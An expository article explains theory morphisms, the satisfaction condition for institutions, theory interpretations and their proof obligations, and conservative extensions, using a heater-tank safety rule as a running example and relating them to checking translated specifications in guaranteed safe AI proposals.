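# Theory morphisms and conservative extensions as checks on translated formal specifications

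## Specifications, vocabularies and a running example

Theory morphisms and conservative extensions are notions from mathematical logic that help check whether a formal specification has kept its meaning after a change of vocabulary. A formal specification describes, in a language exact enough for proofs, what a system must or must not do. A theory morphism is a translation between two formal theories that turns every theorem of the old theory into a theorem of the new one. A conservative extension is an enlarged theory that proves nothing new about the original concepts.

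An engineer writes a safety rule in terms of the sensors and switches that a plant has today. If the plant later gets different sensors, or a colleague wants the rule in another tool's notation, someone has to rewrite it. The new version can look faithful but require less or more than the original, so it needs to be checked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, so many logical systems were in use for specification by the late 1970s that Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed a general theory of them. The theory is based on the "institution", a logical system in which truth is preserved when the notation changes.

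### Signatures, sentences and models

The running example is a tank of liquid with one heater. A sensor gives the temperature as low, ok or high, and the heater is either on or off. The safety rule is that the heater must not be on while the temperature is high.

The vocabulary of a specification is its signature. A signature can list sorts (kinds of thing, such as tanks and valves), functions (such as the temperature of a tank) and predicates (such as "is open"), but it contains no claims about them. The tank example needs only four predicates, Low, Ok, High and On, which take no arguments because there is only one tank. "Off" needs no symbol because it is the negation of On.

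A sentence is any grammatical expression built from these symbols and the logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). For example, High ∧ On is a sentence, and so is Low ∧ High, even though it is false for any working sensor.

To give the symbols a meaning in the simple propositional logic of the tank, one marks each of them true or false. Four symbols allow 2⁴ = 16 such assignments, and most of them are nonsense as descriptions of a tank, for instance the one in which the temperature is low, ok and high at once. Axioms remove the nonsense. For the tank they amount to the claim that exactly one temperature symbol is true:

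- Low ∨ Ok ∨ High
- ¬(Low ∧ Ok), ¬(Low ∧ High), ¬(Ok ∧ High)

Six assignments remain, one for each combination of the three temperatures and two switch positions. Each is a model of the axioms, that is, a structure that gives every symbol of the signature a meaning and makes the axioms true. A model of the tank is therefore its state at a single moment. In richer logics, a model has a set for each sort and a table of values for each function, but the same definition applies.

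A theory is a signature together with axioms and all their consequences. A sentence is a consequence of the axioms, or follows from them, if it is true in every model of the axioms. In propositional and first-order logic, the consequences are exactly the theorems, which are the sentences provable from the axioms. A theory is consistent if it has at least one model. Every sentence follows from an inconsistent theory, because there is no model in which the sentence could be false.

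AI researchers use the word "model" differently. A world model is a description of a system and its surroundings from which one can work out what would happen. Such a description, written in logic, is a theory rather than a model. The four axioms above are the tank's world model, and they have six models in the logician's sense. "Model" on its own will always have that sense here.

### The world model and the safety specification

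The tank's world model, W, is the theory just given. Its safety specification, S, is the single sentence ¬(High ∧ On) over the same signature. S divides the six states as follows.

| Temperature | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | acceptable | acceptable |
| Ok | acceptable | acceptable |
| High | acceptable | forbidden |

W describes the states the tank can be in, including the forbidden state, since a rule against something impossible would have no effect. S picks out the states the tank is allowed to be in. Some of what the operators rely on requires both W and S. For example, the sentence On → (Low ∨ Ok), "if the heater is on, the temperature is low or ok", is true in all five acceptable states, so it follows from W and S together. It does not follow from W alone, because W includes the forbidden state, or from S alone, because S without W allows a tank with the heater on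 and no temperature at all.

Either part can change meaning in translation, and a change in W can remove a guarantee even when the text of S stays the same. Suppose that a new sensor sometimes fails to report, and the engineer who writes the new world model W′ drops the axiom Low ∨ Ok ∨ High to allow for this. W′ has eight models, the old six and two in which there is no reading. The rule is still ¬(High ∧ On), but W′ allows a state with no reading and the heater on, and that state satisfies the rule. On → (Low ∨ Ok) therefore no longer follows, and the operators lose a guarantee that nobody meant to remove.

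A sentence can also move from one part to the other. Suppose the engineer believes that an interlock cuts the heater whenever the temperature is high, and so adds ¬(High ∧ On) to the axioms of W′. Together, W′ and the rule have the same five models as W and S, so comparing the two combinations shows no difference. But relative to W′ every controller is safe, even one that never switches the heater off, because W′ has no state in which the rule is broken. A requirement on the controller has become an assumption about the plant. That may be fine if the interlock works, but if it sticks, the proof no longer shows that the controller is safe. To detect the change, one has to compare W′ with W without including S.

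### Four changes of vocabulary

Four alterations to the tank give the checks something to work on.

In the first, engineers replace the temperature sensor with two, one in the core of the tank and one at the wall. Each gives low, ok or high, so there are now 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states, and the new vocabulary has no single symbol for "the temperature is high".

The second starts from a slightly larger tank with a main heater and a backup heater. Each heater has its own switch, so the tank has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. A new control panel merges the two switches into one, so every old sentence about either heater has to become a sentence about the single switch.

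The third removes a reading. In the simplest case, the temperature sensor disappears and only the symbol On is left. The rule contained High, so someone must now decide what to replace it with.

In the last case, the operators raise the threshold at which the sensor gives "high" from 80 °C to 90 °C. The vocabulary still contains Low, Ok, High and On, and every axiom and the rule stay the same, but High now covers fewer of the real tank's conditions than before.

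### No less and no more

Anyone who carries a specification across such a change needs to check whether the new specification still requires everything the old one did, and whether it settles anything about the old concepts that the old one left open.

To check whether the translation loses anything, we translate the consequences of W and S into the new vocabulary and ask whether they follow from W′ and the new specification S′. In the example of the sensor that can fail to report, one of them does not. A theory has infinitely many consequences, so we can't check each one, but proving the translated axioms is enough. Logicians call the translated axioms that remain to be proved the proof obligations of the translation.

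Additions to a specification can settle sentences that the old version left open. A theory settles a sentence if it proves the sentence or its negation. W and S do not settle Ok ∧ On, so the tank may or may not be at an ok temperature with the heater on. If W′ and S′ prove ¬(Ok ∧ On), then the new version forbids heating at an ok temperature, which the old one allowed. An extension is conservative if every sentence it proves in the old vocabulary was already provable in the old theory.

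When the vocabulary stays the same, both questions can be answered by comparing the lists of states that the two versions accept. The new version requires no less if every state it accepts was accepted before, and it requires no more if every state accepted before is still accepted. When the vocabularies differ, the states can't be compared directly. For example, "core high, wall ok, heater on" can't be compared with "temperature high, heater on" until someone specifies how the old symbols map to the new ones. The answers to both questions depend on which mapping is chosen.

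Additions and losses can both affect safety. A stricter rule can forbid the safe action: if the contents of the tank are dangerous when cold, a ban on heating at an ok temperature removes the means of keeping them warm. An addition to the world model, such as the interlock, can instead make the rule easier to satisfy. In the extreme case, W′ is inconsistent, so everything follows from it, including the translation of every old requirement. It then passes the test for loss but describes no possible tank, and only the test for additions detects the problem.

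### Where the problem arises

Software engineers meet the problem when they refine an abstract design into a concrete program and when they reuse old specifications. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) describes large stores of existing proofs and contracts (formal statements of what a piece of code assumes and guarantees) that developers still search, compare and adapt mostly by hand. These items may differ widely in syntax, level of abstraction and domain vocabulary. The paper presents a research vision, not a finished tool, in which language models suggest which parts of two artefacts correspond and a symbolic matching step enforces types and relations. Mathematicians who work with proof assistants face a similar difficulty. One library may define x/0 as 0 while another leaves it unspecified, so a theorem about division can look the same in both but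 mean different things. In AI safety, the problem arises in proposals for guaranteed safe AI, where a specification depends on a world model that people expect to revise.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is produced by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Formally, it is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some uncertainty has no known probability. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and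 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, in the best case with a proof that others can check. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range.

For the tank, the policy would be the controller that works the switch, the world model would have to cover how the temperature responds to heating, and the specification might limit the probability of ever reaching the forbidden state. W and S as defined above contain no actions, time or probability, so treating a world model as a theory is a simplification. It keeps the feature that matters here, which is that Dalrymple and colleagues express the specification in terms of the world model. If those terms change, the specification has to change too. They might change because the world model must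 be detailed enough to express the specification, while, as Dalrymple and colleagues also note, a more abstract set of states can make verification easier but less accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that would make such revisions during operation, refining a predictive model of their environment while they build the symbolic abstraction used for verification. This work is still mostly prospective, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as challenging to construct.

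The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the largest programme of this kind, and its planners expected specifications to change. The call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) asked for languages with "version control" for world models, specifications and proof certificates, so that a small change to one component would require only small changes elsewhere. It also listed the relations between world models that such a language should be able to express and verify: exact simulation, sound abstraction (the coarse model covers every behaviour of the detailed one) and approximation within a bounded distance. These relations compare the behaviour of two systems, but they do not by themselves establish whether a rule restated for the second system has the same meaning as it did for the first.

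The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that agreement on deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely, and that the agency had moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and verification. The planned tools would let many AI agents branch and merge versions of formal artefacts, and a failed merge would identify the constraint that the combined version violates. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A faulty translation would introduce errors into those specifications and assumptions.

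Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases in which two candidate specifications differ, which is the closest this literature comes to a translation check. They call a specification or a world model "conservative" when it errs on the side of caution, a sense unrelated to conservative extensions. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) does use conservative expansion by definitions, but to test claims about the behaviour of language models. No published work appears to apply theory interpretations or conservativity to the safety specifications of guaranteed safe AI. The case for doing so is an inference from how the framework ties each specification to a world model.

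## Signature morphisms and the satisfaction condition

The simplest change of vocabulary is a renaming. Suppose the tank's operators buy a new control system that describes the same tank in different words. Logicians write the renaming as a function σ from the old words to the new ones, with σ(Low) = Cold, σ(Ok) = Normal, σ(High) = Hot and σ(On) = Heating.

A signature morphism σ maps each symbol of an old signature to a symbol of the same type in a new one. In propositional logic all symbols have the same type, so any function from the old symbols to the new ones is a signature morphism. It may map two old symbols to the same new symbol and leave some new symbols unused, but it must map every old symbol. In first-order logic a signature morphism consists of three maps, one for sorts, one for function symbols and one for predicates, and the last two must agree with the first. For example,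 if σ maps the sort Tank to Vessel and the sort Level to Reading, it must map a function symbol that takes a Tank and returns a Level to one that takes a Vessel and returns a Reading.

### Sentences go forward and models come back

Translating a sentence replaces each old symbol with its image under σ and leaves the connectives unchanged. For example, the safety rule ¬(High ∧ On) becomes ¬(Hot ∧ Heating). Sentences are therefore translated in the same direction as σ, from the old signature to the new one.

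Models move the other way. Let M′ be the state of the new system in which Hot and Heating are true and the other two symbols are false. To find out whether High is true of this state, one looks up σ(High), which is Hot, and checks its value in M′. The same procedure gives a value to every old symbol:

| Old symbol | Its image under σ | Value in M′, and so in the reduct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Cold | false |
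| Ok | Normal | false |
| High | Hot | true |
| On | Heating | true |

Given a signature morphism σ from an old signature to a new one, each model M′ of the new signature has a reduct along σ, written M′|σ, which is a model of the old signature. In propositional logic, the value of p in M′|σ is defined as the value of σ(p) in M′.

For a pure renaming, one could carry models forward as easily as backward, but when the vocabularies differ in other ways, only the backward direction always works. If the new system also has a symbol Alarm, a new state still determines the value of every old symbol, but an old state does not determine whether the alarm is sounding. If σ sends two old symbols to the same new one, an old state in which they have different values corresponds to no new state.

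### The satisfaction condition

There are now two ways to find out whether M′ obeys the old rule. One can translate the rule and evaluate it in M′, or one can take the reduct of M′ and evaluate the rule as it was originally written. In the example M′ violates ¬(Hot ∧ Heating), and its reduct violates ¬(High ∧ On), so the answers agree. The satisfaction condition requires them to agree always. For every signature morphism σ, every sentence φ of the old signature and every model M′ of the new one,

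M′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ φ,

where ⊨ means "satisfies": the sentence on the right is true in the model on the left.

An institution is a logical system that meets this condition. Goguen and Burstall, in *Institutions* (1992), define it by four components:

- a collection of signatures, with the morphisms between them;
- for each signature a set of sentences, and for each morphism a translation of sentences;
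- for each signature a collection of models, and for each morphism a reduct operation in the opposite direction;
- for each signature a satisfaction relation between its models and its sentences.

Translating a sentence along one morphism and then another must also give the same sentence as translating it along their composite, and reducts must respect composition too. The definition does not specify what sentences and models are made of, so it covers equational, first-order and temporal logics.

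Goguen and Burstall sum up the condition in the slogan "Truth is invariant under change of notation". Reynolds, in *Machine-Assisted Proofs for Institutions* (2023), finds this a little misleading. He takes the condition to mean that a sentence's meaning does not depend on the context in which it appears, and some logical systems fail it. For example, suppose a signature has two warnings, Leak and Fire, and we add to propositional logic a sentence AllClear that is true when every symbol in the signature is false. We then extend the signature with a third warning, Smoke, and let AllClear translate to itself. A state in which only Smoke is true does not satisfy AllClear, but its reduct does, because the reduct contains only Leak and Fire, which are both false. A rule about "all warnings" therefore changes meaning whenever someone adds a warning, even if nobody edits the rule. Writing ¬Leak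 ∧ ¬Fire instead avoids this.

### Why the condition holds in first-order logic

For propositional logic, the proof is by induction on the structure of sentences. The base case is a single symbol p. M′ satisfies σ(p) exactly when the reduct satisfies p, because the reduct is defined to give p the value that M′ gives σ(p). If the condition holds for φ, it holds for ¬φ, because negation reverses the truth value on both sides. If it holds for φ and for ψ, it holds for φ ∧ ψ, because a conjunction is true exactly when both parts are. The other connectives are abbreviations for combinations of these two, so the condition holds for every propositional sentence.

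First-order logic adds terms and quantifiers. The reduct interprets an old function symbol as the function that M′ assigns to its image, so an old term has the same value in the reduct as its translation has in M′. A predicate applied to old terms therefore has the same truth value as its translation.

The rule ∀t ¬(High(t) ∧ On(t)), for a plant with many tanks, illustrates the case of quantifiers. Here t ranges over the sort Tank, and in the translated rule it ranges over Vessel. The reduct's set of tanks is the set that M′ assigns to Vessel, so both quantifiers cover the same individuals. By the induction hypothesis, the formula after the quantifier and its translation have the same truth value for each individual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes quantifiers as the step that causes technical trouble, partly because a translated variable must not clash with a constant already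 in the new signature.

### One theory of specification for many logics

Any result that follows from the satisfaction condition alone holds in every institution, so specifiers need to prove it only once. One such result is the shortcut from the previous section, that proving the translated axioms is enough to show that a translation preserves every consequence of the source specification.

Suppose the new theory proves the translated axioms, and let φ be any consequence of the old axioms. Any model M′ of the new theory satisfies the translated axioms, so by the satisfaction condition its reduct satisfies the original axioms. The reduct therefore satisfies φ, and the condition, applied in the other direction, shows that M′ satisfies σ(φ). Since M′ could be any model of the new theory, σ(φ) follows from that theory. Goguen and Burstall call a signature morphism with this property a theory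 morphism. The argument uses no facts about connectives, quantifiers or moments of time, so it applies to a temporal specification as well as to the tank.

The satisfaction condition requires that a translated sentence be true in a model M′ if and only if the original is true in the reduct of M′. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computer scientists have argued that it would be enough for truth in M′ to imply truth in the reduct. The reply was that almost all the general results would then fail. Goguen added that the supposed counterexamples came from mismatched definitions of signature morphism and satisfaction.

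Goguen and Burstall prove that if an institution allows signatures to be glued together along their shared parts, it allows the same for theories. This helps with large specifications. If one team specifies the heater, another specifies the drain valve, and both build on the same description of the tank, gluing their theories together gives a specification that contains that description only once. The designers of two specification languages, CafeOBJ in Japan and CASL in Europe, based them on institutions for reasons like this.

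### Foolish mappings meet the condition too

There are 4⁴ = 256 functions from the tank's four old symbols to its four new ones. Each is a signature morphism, and the satisfaction condition holds for each because the induction does not depend on what the symbols mean.

One of the 256 signature morphisms swaps the two extremes, sending Low to Hot and High to Cold. The rule becomes ¬(Cold ∧ Heating), which forbids heating a cold tank and permits heating a hot one. A state where Cold and Heating are true violates the new rule. In the reduct of that state, High and On are true, which violates the old rule. The two answers agree because the same mistake enters both the translation and the reduct.

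The tank that loses its temperature sensor gives a worse case. Only the symbol On remains, so σ has to send all four old symbols to it. The rule becomes ¬(On ∧ On), which bans heating altogether. The axiom Low ∨ Ok ∨ High becomes a claim that the heater is always on, and ¬(Low ∧ Ok) becomes a claim that it is never on. The satisfaction condition still holds, but trying to prove the translated axioms exposes the problem, since no consistent world model proves both.

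Merging symbols can also add new consequences, which are easier to miss. When the new panel replaces the main and backup switches with one, the natural mapping sends both Main and Backup to On. The old specification left Main → Backup open, since the main heater could run alone, but the formula's translation, On → On, is true in every model. Goguen and Burstall point out that translation along any signature morphism preserves existing consequences but can add new ones. Here, the old state that refuted Main → Backup, with the main heater on and the backup off, is not the reduct of any model of the new signature.

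### Where symbol-to-symbol mappings run out

Other changes leave no suitable signature morphism. When two sensors replace one, the engineers may want "the temperature is high" to mean that either sensor gives a high reading, which is the formula CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh. But a signature morphism has to send High to a single symbol. If they choose CoreHigh, the new rule allows the heater to stay on while the tank wall is too hot, and choosing WallHigh allows it to stay on while the core is too hot. They can instead add a symbol AnyHigh to the new signature, define it as CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh and send High to it, or they can use a theory interpretation, which may send a symbol directly to a formula.

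Similarly, a function symbol with no counterpart in the new language can be mapped to a term. Reynolds illustrates this with a language of truth values whose only operation is NAND, which gives "false" when both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. This language has no symbol for "not", but x NAND x has the same effect. A derived signature treats whole terms as function symbols, so "not" can be mapped to x NAND x. Reducts are still defined, because "not" in the old language can be evaluated as x NAND x in the new one. The definition of an institution allows such morphisms, so the restriction to single symbols comes from the usual choice of morphisms, not from the theory itself.

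Sorts cause more difficulty. *Refinement by interpretation in π-institutions* (Rodrigues, Martins and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a specification has two operations, f and g, that both take an argument of sort s′ and return a result of sort s. The refined version leaves f unchanged but gives g a new, more specialised result sort, s_new. The mapping would have to send s to s for f and to s_new for g. A function cannot map one sort to two different sorts, so no signature morphism takes each operation to its refined version.

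In a plant with many tanks, f might be the measured temperature and g the temperature set by the operators. Both originally return a Level, but the set temperatures later get their own sort, Setting, with finer steps. An old sentence such as measured(t) = set(t) now equates a Level with a Setting, so it is ungrammatical in the new signature. A signature morphism can, however, make the reverse change and merge two sorts into one.

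Rodrigues and colleagues respond by mapping sentences instead of symbols, an approach that Martins, Madeira and Barbosa had introduced for equational specifications. A "multifunction" sends each old sentence to a set of new sentences. The old specification must entail a sentence exactly when the new one entails everything in the corresponding set. This condition is stricter than a theory morphism because it rules out new consequences as well as lost ones. But a refinement may add requirements, so Rodrigues and colleagues ask only that the multifunction meet the strict condition for some specification in the new signature, and that the refined specification preserve the old consequences.

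A signature morphism fixes the translation of every sentence once the symbols are mapped. A multifunction on sentences allows more freedom but leaves much more to decide. The engineers still have to settle what measured(t) = set(t) becomes, perhaps by adding a conversion from Settings to Levels.

### Changing the logic as well as the vocabulary

Sometimes the notation changes more deeply, because the new tool uses another logic. A comorphism is a translation from one institution to another. It sends each signature of the source logic to a signature of the target logic, translates sentences forward by a function α and reads models backward by a function β. Its own satisfaction condition has the familiar form:

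M′ ⊨ α(φ) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ φ.

A translation between logics must also be compatible with signature morphisms, so that renaming symbols before the translation gives the same result as renaming them afterwards. For example, the embedding of propositional logic in first-order logic turns each propositional symbol into a predicate with no arguments and leaves the sentences unchanged.

Engineers use comorphisms to borrow proof tools. A specification may be easiest to write and read in a logic that has no good theorem prover, so they translate it into one that does and prove things there. If a sentence follows from the specification in the source logic, its translation follows from the translated specification in the target logic, by the same argument as for theory morphisms. To apply the target logic's proofs to the original specification, engineers need the converse, which can fail.

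Goguen and Burstall's version of first-order logic requires every sort to have at least one member, whereas Reynolds's allows empty sorts. If the source logic allows empty sorts, the target logic forbids them, and the comorphism leaves every sentence unchanged, then the satisfaction condition holds trivially. In the source logic, "every tank has its heater off" does not imply "some tank has its heater off", because a plant with no tanks satisfies only the first. The target logic has no such model, so the implication is valid there, and the prover would certify a statement that the source specification never guaranteed.

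The safeguard is to check that every source model M is β(M′) for some target model M′. Suppose φ does not follow from the specification in the source logic. Then some source model M satisfies the specification but not φ. Any target model M′ with β(M′) = M satisfies the translated specification but not α(φ), so a sound prover cannot derive α(φ). A comorphism that passes this check is conservative. One definition of a conservative extension applies the same requirement on models to an enlarged vocabulary within one logic. The embedding of propositional logic in first-order logic passes the check, since any assignment of truth values to Low, Ok, High and On is also a model for four predicates without arguments.

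### Machine-checked institutions

Proofs of the satisfaction condition are repetitive and easy to get wrong. Reynolds therefore built a framework for institutions in Rocq (then known as Coq), a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof mechanically. The framework contains what he believes to be the first machine-checked proof of the condition for first-order logic with equality. He also tried a range of candidate institutions, and the framework quickly revealed that most of them were faulty. Reynolds worries less about bugs in the proof assistant than about whether the definitions typed into it match the mathematics they represent.

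The framework also covers Event-B, a language in which engineers develop a system by refining an abstract description step by step. Event-B originally got its meaning from proof obligations. Farrell, Monahan and Power (2022) explain that this makes it hard to treat modules formally or to connect Event-B with other languages, and they instead give it a semantics as an institution. Reynolds combined a version of this institution with linear temporal logic, whose sentences describe what holds always, eventually or at the next moment. In *Heterogeneous Specification via Institutions for Event-B and Temporal Logic*, presented at a workshop in June 2026, Flynn, Farrell and colleagues continued this work with an institution for temporal logic, which they used to demonstrate temporal properties of Event-B specifications.

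Beg and colleagues want to apply such results to specifications written by AI systems. They propose translating fragments from one formalism to another along institution morphisms, which resemble comorphisms but translate signatures in the opposite direction. A machine-checked satisfaction condition would assure users that translation between the logics preserves satisfaction, but it would still hold if a language model had wrongly matched High with Cold.

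## Theory interpretations and their proof obligations

A signature morphism must map the symbol High to a single symbol, and no single symbol is a good choice when two sensors replace one. A theory interpretation can instead map High to a formula, such as CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh. A short list of proofs then shows whether every consequence of the old specification, once translated, still holds in the new one.

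Sentences translate as before, except that a formula now takes the place of each old symbol. The rule ¬(High ∧ On) becomes ¬((CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh) ∧ On), which bans heating when either sensor gives a high reading. Low and Ok need formulas too, and the obvious ones are CoreLow ∨ WallLow and CoreOk ∨ WallOk. But the old world model has the axiom ¬(Low ∧ High), so the new one would have to prove

¬((CoreLow ∨ WallLow) ∧ (CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh)).

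This translation fails because the core may be high while the wall is low. At least one translated axiom is false in the 12 of 18 states where the sensors disagree, because the tank then has two temperatures at once. Using the hotter reading works better. High remains CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh, Low becomes CoreLow ∧ WallLow, and Ok becomes the conjunction of their negations. All four axioms then hold in all 18 states.

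A translation assigns formulas of the new theory to the symbols of the old one, and extends this assignment to every sentence. It is an interpretation if it turns every theorem of the old theory into a theorem of the new. There may be several interpretations of one theory in another. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, gives the example of monoids, whose theory describes an associative operation with an identity element. One theory morphism into the real numbers maps the operation to addition and the identity to 0, and another maps them to multiplication and 1. The theorem that a monoid has only one identity element becomes the fact that 0 is the only additive identity under the first morphism, and that 1 is the only multiplicative identity under the second.

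### Sorts, subsets and restricted quantifiers

The single-tank specification has no sorts, but the specification for a plant with many tanks has a sort Tank. Its rule is ∀t ¬(High(t) ∧ On(t)), where t ranges over Tank. Suppose the new control system's specification puts tanks, boilers and drains in one sort, Vessel, marks the tanks with a predicate IsTank, and keeps the names High and On. No sort in the new signature contains exactly the tanks, so the translation has to select them with IsTank.

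Farmer (1994), in *A General Method for Safely Overwriting Theories in Mechanized Mathematics Systems*, defines translations for first-order logic that can do this. A sort may go to another sort or to a predicate with one argument, which picks out a subset. If Tank goes to IsTank, every quantifier over tanks has to carry the restriction. Writing φ′ for the translation of φ:

- ∀t φ becomes ∀v (IsTank(v) → φ′)
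- ∃t φ becomes ∃v (IsTank(v) ∧ φ′)

The first line uses → because ∧ would make the sentence imply that every vessel is a tank. The second uses ∧ because → would make "some tank is high" true if there were any boiler. The safety rule becomes ∀v (IsTank(v) → ¬(High(v) ∧ On(v))), which does not constrain boilers.

A theory interpretation maps a constant to a term without free variables. It may map a function symbol to a term with a placeholder for each argument, and a predicate to a formula with such placeholders.

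### Four kinds of obligation

Suppose the old plant theory also has a constant, main, for the main tank, and a function, overflow, that maps each tank to the one it overflows into. Both keep their names in the new system. Farmer lists four kinds of sentence that must be provable in the new theory.

| Kind of obligation | What the new theory has to prove | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | The translation of each old axiom | ∀v (IsTank(v) → ¬(Low(v) ∧ High(v))) |
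| Sort nonemptiness | Each sort's image has a member | ∃v IsTank(v) |
| Constant | Each constant lands in the image of its sort | IsTank(main) |
| Function | Each function, applied to members of the right sorts' images, gives a member of the right image | ∀v (IsTank(v) → IsTank(overflow(v))) |

Only the axiom obligations come from what the engineers wrote; the rest come from the logic. In Farmer's version of first-order logic, every sort has a member, every constant names a member of its sort, and every function returns a value in its result sort. The old theory therefore has theorems such as ∃t (t = t) without an axiom for them. When the translation maps Tank to a subset of Vessel, the logic no longer guarantees these facts about tanks, so they must be proved in the new theory. If the translation maps every sort to a whole sort, they hold automatically.

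If the constant and function obligations are skipped, a theorem's translation can be false even though every axiom's translation holds. The old theory proves that if every tank's heater is off, then the main tank's heater is off. Suppose the translation maps the constant for the main tank to a boiler. The translated theorem is then false when the boiler's heater is on and every tank's heater is off. The constant obligation fails in this case because the boiler is not a tank. Similarly, the function obligation would fail if the last tank overflowed into a drain, which is not a tank.

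### The Interpretation Theorem

By Farmer's Interpretation Theorem, a translation is an interpretation if all its obligations are theorems of the new theory. A theory with finitely many symbols and axioms has finitely many obligations, so a finite number of proofs is enough to carry over infinitely many theorems. Each obligation is also necessary, because it is the translation of a theorem of the old theory, and an interpretation must translate every such theorem into a theorem of the new one.

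The proof extends the argument about reducts from signature morphisms. It starts with any model of the new plant theory, which is a set of vessels with their states and connections.

1. Build a smaller structure for the old vocabulary. Its tanks are the vessels that satisfy IsTank, and each old symbol has the meaning of its translation, restricted to those vessels.
2. The nonemptiness, constant and function obligations ensure that this structure is well formed. It has at least one tank, main is one of its tanks, and overflow never leads outside it.
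3. An old sentence is true in the smaller structure exactly when its translation is true in the larger one. The proof is by induction, as for the satisfaction condition. At the quantifier step, "every tank" in the smaller structure covers the same individuals as "every vessel that is a tank" in the larger one.
4. The translated axioms are true in the larger structure, so by step 3 the smaller one is a model of the old theory. The rest of the argument is the same as for theory morphisms.

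The construction also shows that if the new theory is consistent, so is the old one, because any model of the new theory yields a model of the old. Farmer calls this relative satisfiability. A logician can therefore show that an unfamiliar theory is consistent by interpreting it in a trusted one, such as the arithmetic of the real numbers. The converse fails because a consistent old theory can be interpreted in an inconsistent new one.

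### Specware and the mediator

Specware, a system from the Kestrel Institute in California, supports the development of programs by stepwise refinement, in which each specification gives way to a more detailed one until the last can become code. Srinivas and Jüllig (1994), in *Specware*, judge ordinary morphisms too weak for the refinements that normally occur in software development. Their remedy keeps the mapping from symbol to symbol and enlarges the target. An interpretation of a specification A in a specification B consists of a third specification, the mediator A-as-B, and two morphisms into it:

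A → A-as-B ← B

The mediator contains everything in B and new symbols defined in terms of B's symbols. For the tank, B is the specification with two sensors. The mediator adds the symbol AnyHigh, defined as CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh, and High maps to AnyHigh. To get a model of A from a model of B, one works out the values of the defined symbols and then takes the reduct along A → A-as-B.

This works only if the mediator is a definitional extension of B, so that the new symbols add no new claims about the old ones. According to Srinivas (1996), in *Refinement of Parameterized Algebraic Specifications*, defining a function f requires giving a formula φ(x, y) and proving in B that for every x there is exactly one y with φ(x, y), before adding the axiom f(x) = y ↔ φ(x, y). Suppose engineers define neighbour(t) as the tank that shares a pipe with t. If B does not specify how many pipes each tank has,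 this definition adds the claim that every tank shares a pipe with exactly one other. An obligation proved using that claim has not been proved from B.

Kestrel Institute's *Specware Language Manual* (1998) illustrates the method by representing sets as bags, unordered collections that may contain the same element more than once. It is an axiom of sets that inserting an element twice in succession has the same result as inserting it once. Simply renaming the set operations as bag operations makes this axiom false, because the bag then holds two copies.

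The mediator defines a sort of bags without duplicates and a new insertion operation that leaves a bag unchanged if the element is already there. The new operation is needed because ordinary bag insertion can add a second copy, producing a bag outside the sort, which in Farmer's terms violates a function obligation. With these definitions, the axioms for sets hold for the new sort and its operations.

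A mediator can also define sorts that are not subsets. The manual's next example represents bags as sequences. Order matters in a sequence but not in a bag, so each bag corresponds to a class of sequences that differ only in order. The bag containing X and Y becomes the class containing [X, Y] and [Y, X]. Farmer's first-order translations don't allow this, because they must map each sort to an existing sort or a subset of one. He notes that they also can't build a sort of pairs from two given sorts, although a more expressive logic can.

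### Composing interpretations

A specification may go through many revisions, and nobody wants to compare each version with the original from scratch. Interpretations compose: if the theorems of A become theorems of B, and those of B become theorems of C, then the theorems of A become theorems of C. In Specware the composition must also produce a single mediator. The two interpretations are

A → A-as-B ← B and B → B-as-C ← C.

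B maps into both mediators, so Specware combines them by merging the two images of each symbol of B into one symbol. Category theorists call this construction a pushout. The result contains C, the definitions of B's symbols in terms of C's, and the definitions of A's symbols in terms of B's.

Srinivas shows that the glued specification is a proper mediator for A and C. It extends B-as-C only by definitions, because A-as-B extends B only by definitions. It therefore also extends C only by definitions, because B-as-C does. In the manual's example, composing sets-as-bags with bags-as-sequences represents the set {X, Y} by the class of [X, Y] and [Y, X].

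If we interpret the tank's single-sensor theory in the two-sensor theory, and then interpret the two-sensor theory in a later version, the two steps combine into an interpretation of the single-sensor theory in the later version, with no further proofs. An error of meaning in either step carries over to the combined interpretation.

### Generating the obligations in IMPS and PVS

Writing out the obligations by hand is tedious, and it is easy to forget one. IMPS, a proof assistant that Farmer developed with Joshua Guttman and Javier Thayer, generates them from a list of pairs. To interpret monoids in the real numbers under addition, for example, the user pairs the monoid's sort with the reals, its operation with + and its identity element with 0. IMPS first checks that the pairs are syntactically valid. It then generates the obligations and removes those that are trivial or are instances of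 theorems it already has for the target theory. On request, it also tries to prove the rest by simplification.

If no obligations remain, IMPS marks the translation as an interpretation. Otherwise it reports the outstanding obligations, and the user can prove them, add them to the target theory's theorems and run the check again. An outstanding obligation may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the simplifier to prove.

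A successful interpretation saves work later. For instance, IMPS can interpret the theory of groups in itself by reversing the order of multiplication. The left cancellation law then becomes the right cancellation law, so only one of them needs a proof.

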